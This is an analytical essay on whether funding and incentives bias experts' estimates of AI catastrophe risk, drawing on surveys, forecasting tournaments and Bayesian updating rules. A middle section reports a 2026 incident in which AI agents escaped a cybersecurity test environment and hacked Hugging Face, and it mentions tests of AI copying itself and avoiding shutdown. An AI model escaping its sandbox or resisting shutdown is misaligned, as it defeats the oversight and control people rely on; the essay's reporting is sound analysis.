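Medians can hide differences between the groups because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many researchers in both groups say exactly 5%, a fair number of industry workers could lower their estimates without changing the median. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone can compare the full distributions. The industry workers who responded may also be unusual. When AI Impacts looked up a sample of the people it had invited, the share of industry workers among respondents was 61% of their share among nonrespondents.

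### People who chose to be there

A critic might cite the gap between the AI safety leaders' median of 25% and the AI researchers' 5% as a measure of what money does, but selection alone could produce a gap of this size. On the ESPAI question closest to the leaders', AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The less worried half must therefore have averaged 5% or less. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the more worried half must have averaged at least:

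(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.5 = 27.4%

The leaders' mean was 34%. Inviting only the more worried half of ordinary AI researchers would therefore bring the average most of the way to that figure, without anyone changing their mind. The summit's organisers must have been more selective than that. Money may still have affected the leaders' estimates, but their high average isn't evidence that it did.

The leaders' other answers provide a modest test of self-interest. People who exaggerate a danger to attract money should want more money spent on it. But when the survey asked how the community should change its spending, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. The top choices included advocacy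 and policy work, which some attendees presumably do for a living. The published results don't give each person's job, so readers can't check whether people chose their own area.

The Harvard audience is useful because most of its members probably didn't earn their living from AI safety. Of the 89 people, 22 worked outside both academia and science, and 13 were retired. Nobody asked who paid them, but the retirees probably had nothing to gain financially from predicting disaster. Before the talk, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, well above the leaders' 34%.

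These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they had to assume in their answers that AI companies would face little outside interference. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the average. We therefore can't infer from the result what unfunded people in general think. It does show that selection and wording can produce a very high average in a group, with little influence from salaries.

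Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, gave the talk and co-authored the study. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so he has a stake in the result. After the talk and a discussion that included counterarguments, the audience's average estimate rose to 56.9%. People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If an hour of argument can raise unpaid newcomers' estimates by 12 points, anyone comparing funded and unfunded people needs to record how many such events each person has attended.

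### Familiarity and funding

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Another concept was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

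Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but worried people are also more likely to look for this research, and safety researchers learn its vocabulary at work. His survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Although its title mentions p(doom), it didn't ask respondents for one.

Field reports average agreement with each statement by profession, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Every average he gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The gap between industry and academia is in the direction you would expect if incentives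 shaped the answers, but with apparently only 14 people from industry, it could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were also the least likely to agree that safety work wastes time, which you would not expect from a simple account of their interests.

His results are most useful for planning a matched study. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, so it is hard to find unfunded people who know the arguments as well as safety researchers do. Finding 60 of them would take nearly 300 survey responses and, at his response rate of 10%, close to 3,000 invitations, which is far fewer than AI Impacts sent for its 2023 survey.

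### Did ESPAI's funders shape its answers?

ESPAI's funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of AI safety's main donors. Several researchers objected to the survey's approach in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He noted that respondents had to assume for some questions that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

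Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. On her own bias, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. She said her colleagues' beliefs about the risk were "more all over the place than people think". Her reply makes deliberate distortion seem less likely, but people who disagree about the answer can still share assumptions about which questions matter.

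The objection about wording is serious. In 2022 a separate team asked 327 computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Some people who would write "5%" in a survey that asks for a probability may tick "disagree" in this one, so a journalist could get opposite headlines from the two surveys.

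ESPAI's public data allow a partial test. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. If question order influences answers, the two halves should give different estimates. In a stronger test, Dietterich or another critic would write a rival set of questions, and each researcher would receive one of the two versions at random.

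Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts has ruled out one version of this problem, in which less worried researchers start the survey but don't answer the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and the median estimate would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped those questions had been among the least worried.

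The 85% of invited researchers who never took part are a bigger worry. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of all the researchers invited. If they were twice as likely, they would make up 41%, and the true median would be below 5%. Neither ratio is extreme. AI Impacts did use a neutral invitation, and it also has a good reply to this worry. People who had barely thought about the subject had little reason to respond out of concern, yet their median was no lower. Researchers who had studied in Asia also gave higher estimates and were less likely to respond, so including the missing answers could even have raised the result. The true median could be somewhat below 5%, but response bias is unlikely to have turned a negligible figure into 5%.

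### Unpaid activists and a missing question

Volunteers would make a particularly good comparison group. Campaigns such as PauseAI, which calls for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, rely on mostly unpaid people with strong views about the danger. If these volunteers had started with the same estimates as the staff of safety organisations and now gave numbers just as high, salaries would be unlikely to explain the staff's views, though the approval of fellow campaigners could still explain both groups' estimates. If the volunteers now gave higher numbers than the staff, paid work might even lower people's estimates, perhaps because professionals need the respect of officials and academics.

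No published survey seems to have asked volunteers and staff the same risk question, and no public dataset seems to record both people's risk estimates and who pays them. ESPAI separates industry from academia, but a professor counts as an academic whether their laboratory depends on AI safety grants or has funding from Google.

AI Impacts could fill much of this gap by asking respondents to its next survey what share of their income or research budget comes from organisations that aim to reduce AI risk, and what estimate they would have given before they first received such funding. Answers to the second question would be a poor substitute for estimates recorded at the time. About 280 of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of very advanced AI. If half of a similar group had safety funding and their estimates varied as much as the leaders' did,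 the survey could reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points between funded and unfunded respondents.

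## How estimates moved when AI capabilities changed

Within days, news about AI capabilities reaches almost everyone who follows the subject, regardless of who pays them. Researchers can therefore compare how much each group's estimates change after the same news, and check whether reassuring news changes them as readily as alarming news.

Most news about AI capabilities concerns how fast AI is improving, so it bears directly on AGI timelines and only indirectly on risk. Someone can come to expect powerful AI ten years sooner without thinking it any more likely to cause a catastrophe. A change in forecast dates therefore doesn't by itself show that the risk, or anyone's estimate of it, has changed.

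### Earlier dates, same risk

In AI Impacts' ESPAI survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence became much earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts uses that term for the stage when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of reaching it by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060.

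The median risk estimate stayed at 5%, which is compatible with respondents expecting advanced AI sooner. Respondents answer the risk question on the assumption that such AI will exist, so an earlier arrival is a reason to give a higher estimate only if haste makes a bad outcome more likely.

How far the forecasts moved depends on the question. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as asking when they could do every task. The forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but was still 69 years later than the forecast for every task. For 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, the average forecast moved just one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

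Another difference in wording affected the forecasts even more than the year's news did. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years implied 34 years. The shift since 2022 still seems real, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the 2022 round's combined forecast. But comparing a date from one wording with a date from the other could show a 17-year change when nobody had changed their mind.

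### How important people expect AI to be

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP gives better evidence of people changing their minds because it surveys the same participants repeatedly. In its first wave, in mid-2025, they forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. Participants gave a probability for each level, and the expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

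The institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

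A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Individual answers moved in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

Superforecasters' estimates moved about twice as far as the experts', and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. If professional rewards were inflating the experts' estimates, the gap should have grown as both groups saw the same news. The narrowing is only weak evidence against the incentive-inflation hypothesis, because few of the experts are safety researchers and the scale measures importance rather than harm. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States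 over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, who also expected the smallest effect.

### Forecasters who moved both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has published an unusually detailed record of how its members' timelines changed. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly in 2027. It made the group well known, which gave its members a reason to stand by an early date.

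The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the year by which each of two forecasters saw a 50% chance of AGI, here meaning AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
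| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their dates later by more than two years. Kokotajlo wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model and then the results of a new model.

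They reversed direction in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in April both moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because new models could complete longer programming tasks than they had expected. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months, and he revised that to every four months. The group moved the dates slightly earlier again in its August update.

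The largest revision came in November, after the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of occurring by November. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

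A surprise that large should change a forecaster's mind if the measurement is right. The 2025 revisions to later dates also count against the idea that people in AI safety revise their forecasts only in the alarming direction. They don't rule out an effect of incentives, since a forecaster whose scenario is tied to 2027 may want to choose a later date before the scenario is proved wrong. The revisions also concern dates rather than the probability of catastrophe.

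Lifland's notes mention influences other than new data. In 2021 he deliberately discounted the short timelines of people in AI safety, because he thought the field attracted people who already held them. By mid-2024 he had moved his own date from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Readers can't tell from his record whether those people gave him good arguments or he drifted towards their views.

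In its August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views when they chose their model's inputs. They had tried to choose them before seeing the results, but Lifland saw the output of a simplified version before choosing some of his. Forecasters can have this kind of bias without a funder's influence, simply because they are attached to a forecast they have already published.

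Some of the apparent movement came from comparing different quantities. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. The group also decided in August that its forecasts would assume no deliberate slowdown in AI development. Its members had previously been inconsistent about this, and the new assumption would make some dates earlier even without new evidence about AI.

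### Reactions to slower progress and to an attack

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing after years of anticipation. MIT Technology Review then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, most of them had moved their timelines slightly later but remained just as committed to their cause. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being imminent.

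The interviews can't show whether anyone's risk estimate fell, because they didn't record estimates from before and after GPT-5. A slight delay may also justify only a slight fall, which would be hard to notice in an interview. A critic therefore couldn't use the interviews to prove that no evidence would reassure the interviewees.

People on the other side also read the news in a way that suited them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". One disappointing model is a reasonable basis for expecting AGI later, but it is little evidence of whether AGI would be dangerous. Sacks favoured lighter regulation, so his reaction followed his policy position at least as closely as the safety researchers' reactions followed theirs.

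The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was different because it showed how AI systems behave as well as what they can do. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked into the platform. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and described what had surprised her.

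*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a more personal account by an employee of an AI safety organisation. Before the attack, the writer had put the risk at 5% to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without believing that anything very extreme would happen. The writer now regards a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, but still thinks a change of course is more likely than not. The post doesn't give a new probability, so the size of the update is unknown.

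The writer is unusually frank about motives, and attributes the earlier scepticism partly to wanting an emotionally tolerable view, even though the job might have seemed to reward a higher estimate. But the writer also says that the change has brought clarity and more confidence that the work is worthwhile. That confidence is a reward for believing in the danger, and such rewards can sustain a motivated belief. The attack may therefore have corrected the writer's bias towards a comforting view while strengthening a bias towards believing in the danger.

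Staff at AI companies have reasons to play such an event down, but not all of them did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, as apparently spooked. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher sceptical of AI risk, saw less reason for alarm. He argued that the agent was still pursuing a short-sighted objective people had given it and had no stake in its own survival. If he is right, the attack should barely change the risk estimate of someone who mainly fears that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. It should matter more to anyone who thinks an AI pursuing an assigned task could be just as dangerous.

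A survey of reactions would need to record when each person learned of the attack, because the facts came out in stages. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, agents started to break loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. The public learned some of this at the end of July and much more in August. OpenAI employees may therefore have changed their estimates before outsiders knew anything had happened.

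### What would change each side's mind

One way to judge reactions more fairly is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, in a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists in relevant fields who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants.

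The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. They then read, wrote and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

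| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group started at odds of 1 to 3 and ended at odds of 1 to 4. Six of its members lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. An impressive new model had therefore made some worried people less worried, which is the opposite of what the incentive-inflation hypothesis predicts. But the group had only 11 members, and they knew that a major funder of AI safety was paying for the project, which could have encouraged them either to sound alarmed or to appear open-minded.

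Differences in AGI timelines don't explain the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, but their final odds of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 200. The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a fairly similar 30%.

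The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group said they would become less worried if it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

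Most of the other useful questions mattered to only one side. The sceptics named the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group named progress on alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether people they respected had changed their minds. The near-term economic effects of AI, a popular subject in public debate, mattered little to either group.

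Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and the institute doesn't appear to have resolved any of them early. The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting the condition in the question about METR, since agents escaped their test environment and gained access to outside computers. But hacking another company is not the same as surviving independently and resisting shutdown. Someone would have to compare METR's findings with the question's original wording to decide whether they count. If they do count, a sceptic whose estimate stayed the same would need to explain why, because the sceptics have already said that such findings should make them more worried.

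### How far a risk estimate should move

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to an outcome if some other event happens, so making one commits them to an update in advance. The institute illustrated this with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures average 1%, as they must if the sceptic is consistent. If the event then happened and the sceptic stayed at 1%, or jumped to 20%, other people could ask what else had changed.

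*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from LEAP's ninth wave, conducted in May and June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

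| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two possible worlds. An expert's overall estimate for 2100 should then be:

risk = (probability of rapid progress × 10%) + (probability of slow progress × 2%)

Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. If the expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, the total risk is 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%. If a series of impressive models raises that chance to 60%, the total risk becomes 6% + 0.8% = 6.8%. The odds of rapid progress have risen 4.5-fold, but the odds of catastrophe only about 1.75-fold, because the expert thinks rapid progress usually ends without a catastrophe.

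Even certainty of rapid progress would raise the estimate only to 10%, so an expert who went from 4% to 15% must also have come to think that rapid progress, slow progress or both are more dangerous than before. The Hugging Face attack could justify such a change, since it might persuade someone that the risk under rapid progress is 20% instead of 10%. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, the total would then be 12.8%. A higher score on a programming test would be a much weaker reason to change the estimated risk under rapid progress.

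The same calculation applies to reassuring news. If disappointing models lowered the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 10%, the estimate should fall from 4% to 2.8%. Some safety researchers may think powerful AI is about equally dangerous whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045, so a short delay would give them little reason to lower an estimate for the whole century. But then they can't cite faster progress alone as a reason to raise it. Someone who raises the estimate when AI speeds up but doesn't lower it when AI slows down is being inconsistent, unless the news also changed their view of how dangerous the technology is.

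Real estimates are harder to break down than those in this example, because LEAP's scenarios also include a moderate one and a group's median forecasts don't have to combine as neatly as one person's. LEAP's answers are still an excellent baseline, because it collected them just before the attack and several months before METR's findings about Anthropic. The institute could ask the same people again how likely rapid progress is and how dangerous each scenario would be. It could then calculate how much of any rise in their overall estimates came from expecting faster progress, and compare people with different employers.

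### Predictable worry

Even without conditional forecasts, a series of estimates can reveal problems. A rational person's estimate should have no predictable drift, which means that the average of all the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal today's:

expected future estimate = current estimate

If Ana puts the risk at 10% but expects to put it at 15% on average after the next model comes out, she already has a reason to say 15% today.

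The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, examined this rule in an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4. He had noticed people, himself included, becoming much more worried each time they met a new model, even when they had expected it to be good. In an earlier report he had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

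Carlsmith's explanation is that people can accept an argument intellectually but still expect, at a gut level, that life will go on as normal. That expectation changes when they see the technology for themselves. This would make estimates drift upwards without any financial or social reward, and it closely matches the safety employee's account of the Hugging Face attack. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complained that many people reacting to METR's report on Anthropic were making updates that the companies' own statements should have prompted months earlier. Some of them may have had a good reason to wait, however, because an outside evaluator's confirmation was new evidence for anyone who suspected the companies of hype.

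The no-drift rule allows rises to be more or less likely than falls. Carlsmith uses an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will tell you. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero. The average is still 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%.

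A person who expects AGI by 2070 but thinks it will probably be safe may become slightly more worried each year as the chance of avoiding AGI altogether shrinks. A series of small rises in a person's risk estimate is therefore compatible with careful reasoning.

However, a rational person can never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will one day be x times as high. If Ana's estimate is 10%, she must think there is at most a one in three chance that it will ever reach 30%. The limit is much tighter for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%, so if an impressive but widely expected model raises their estimate that far, the original number was probably too low. The same limit applies in reverse to people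 who are nearly certain of disaster, who should think they are unlikely ever to become hopeful.

### Movement and certainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a check on belief changes that doesn't require judging what each piece of news was worth. People who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain as they learn. Someone who keeps swinging back and forth without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

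They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

Uncertainty at any moment is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the difference between the start and the end:

reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_end(1 − p_end)

The no-drift rule implies that a rational person's expected movement equals their expected reduction. When an estimate changes from p to q, movement minus reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The first factor is fixed before the news arrives, and the second averages zero if there is no drift, so the product averages zero too.

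Suppose that Ana gives estimates of 10%, 25%, 12%, 30% and 15% in five successive surveys. Her movement is:

0.15² + 0.13² + 0.18² + 0.15² ≈ 0.094

Her uncertainty rose from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the reduction is −0.0375. Her movement exceeds the reduction by about 0.13, although the two should be equal on average.

This looks bad for Ana, but the rule holds on average over many possible histories, and she has lived through only one. The news may really have alternated between alarming and reassuring. Members of the AI Futures Project made the same distinction when a reader asked whether another year of data would make them more certain about their dates. They replied that on average it should, but their uncertainty "could easily go up".

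Augenblick and Rabin show how extreme one series has to be before it convincingly fails the test. If a rational person starts at 10%, their total movement until the truth comes out will average 0.09. Movement can't be negative, so there is at most a 5% chance that it will exceed 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8. Ana would need 80 swings of 15 percentage points to reach that total. More refined methods lower the threshold, but not by nearly enough for her five answers to fail. A single series of very small changes can never fail, however stubborn the person is.

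Combining many people's estimates makes the test much stronger if the estimates are reasonably independent. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard version only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take 32 people with series like Ana's. But people who follow AI react to the same events. If AI advanced faster than anyone could reasonably have expected, a thousand rational people might all raise their estimates together. Surveying more people would not solve this problem, because they would all be reacting to the same history of AI.

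The test also doesn't work on the AGI dates that the AI Futures Project publishes. It works on probabilities because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecast date has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of changes in an expected value can be rational under some circumstances. Testing the dates would also require knowing how uncertain the forecasters were when they made each forecast.

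Even a clear failure of the test wouldn't show that incentives were responsible. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters' estimates for nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Most of those forecasters presumably had no career stake in the answers. Overreacting to news or forgetting earlier information produces too much movement, and underreacting produces too little. Careless answers also add movement, so Geoffrey Hinton's widely varying estimates would look irrational even if his private view had never changed.

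Incentives could also affect the result in either direction. If rewards keep pushing up the estimate of someone who starts at 10%, the estimate will move too much for the certainty gained. If rewards do the same to someone who starts at 80%, the estimate will move too little, because it approaches certainty in small, steady steps. Combining the two people's results could hide the effect completely.

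Augenblick and Rabin mention a variation that better suits the charge that incentives drive risk estimates. It looks for drift towards a belief that someone is thought to prefer. A critic would have to name that belief in advance, for instance by predicting that grant-funded researchers will drift towards 30% and company employees towards 1%. Researchers would then compare both groups with people who follow the same news but have no stake in it. If only the people with a stake drifted towards the predicted numbers, incentives would become a more plausible explanation, though friends and colleagues could be influencing them in the same direction.

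## Have past forecasts erred in the direction of the incentive?

Bias in people's AI risk estimates is hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer yet, but many of the same people have also made forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If incentives push people towards alarm, those who gain from alarm should have overestimated the speed of progress or the severity of harm more often than people with nothing to gain.

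Comparing a forecaster's errors with other people's is essential because surprises affect everyone's forecasts. If AI progress unexpectedly speeds up, nearly every earlier forecast will turn out too slow. Even the forecasts of someone who habitually exaggerates will be too slow, though by less than other people's.

### Scoring without picking favourites

Critics often cite a single memorable wrong forecast. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken prediction that radiologists would lose their jobs as an argument against AI "doomerism". But Hinton made that prediction in 2016, when he worked for Google. A wish to excite people about AI explains the prediction at least as well as a wish to frighten them.

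Whole collections of forecasts can have the same fault. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters were right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions and had graded four of the first five that came due as misses. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, which would make them fail more often.

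Marking forecasts right or wrong also hides how far off they were, and in which direction. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39, but their forecast would also have been marked wrong if it had taken 11. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals don't separate predictions that were too bold from those that were too timid.

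A fair scorer would choose a cut-off date, collect every forecast the chosen people had made by then, and decide which direction counts as alarming before looking at the outcomes. For a quantity such as revenue, the error can be the forecast divided by the result. For a yes-or-no question about something alarming, it is:

error = probability given − outcome

Each forecast's error is the probability given minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 30% to an alarming event that then happened was too calm, with an error of −0.7. An unbiased forecaster's errors should average about zero over many independent questions. The scorer would then compare the average error of people with a stake to that of people without one.

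Forecasters can make such scoring easier. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five kinds of activity, such as mathematics and game design. For each, it names one task that the forecaster thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Several failures on the easier tasks would suggest that the forecaster overestimated AI, and several successes on the harder ones would suggest an underestimate.

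### Most people expected AI to be slower

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 XPT tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

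| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts, who had also given higher estimates of extinction risk, therefore underestimated the pace of AI progress, but by less than the superforecasters did. This counts against the idea that the experts had exaggerated the pace, but it is weaker evidence that they had better judgement. Suppose the evidence in 2022 warranted a probability of 10% for an event, and a habit of talking up AI raised the experts' forecast to 25%. If the event then happened, their inflated forecast would score better than the 10% forecast.

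The tournament's climate questions provide a useful check because technology progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this time their forecasts were further off. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in the technologies they follow, whether they fear or welcome them.

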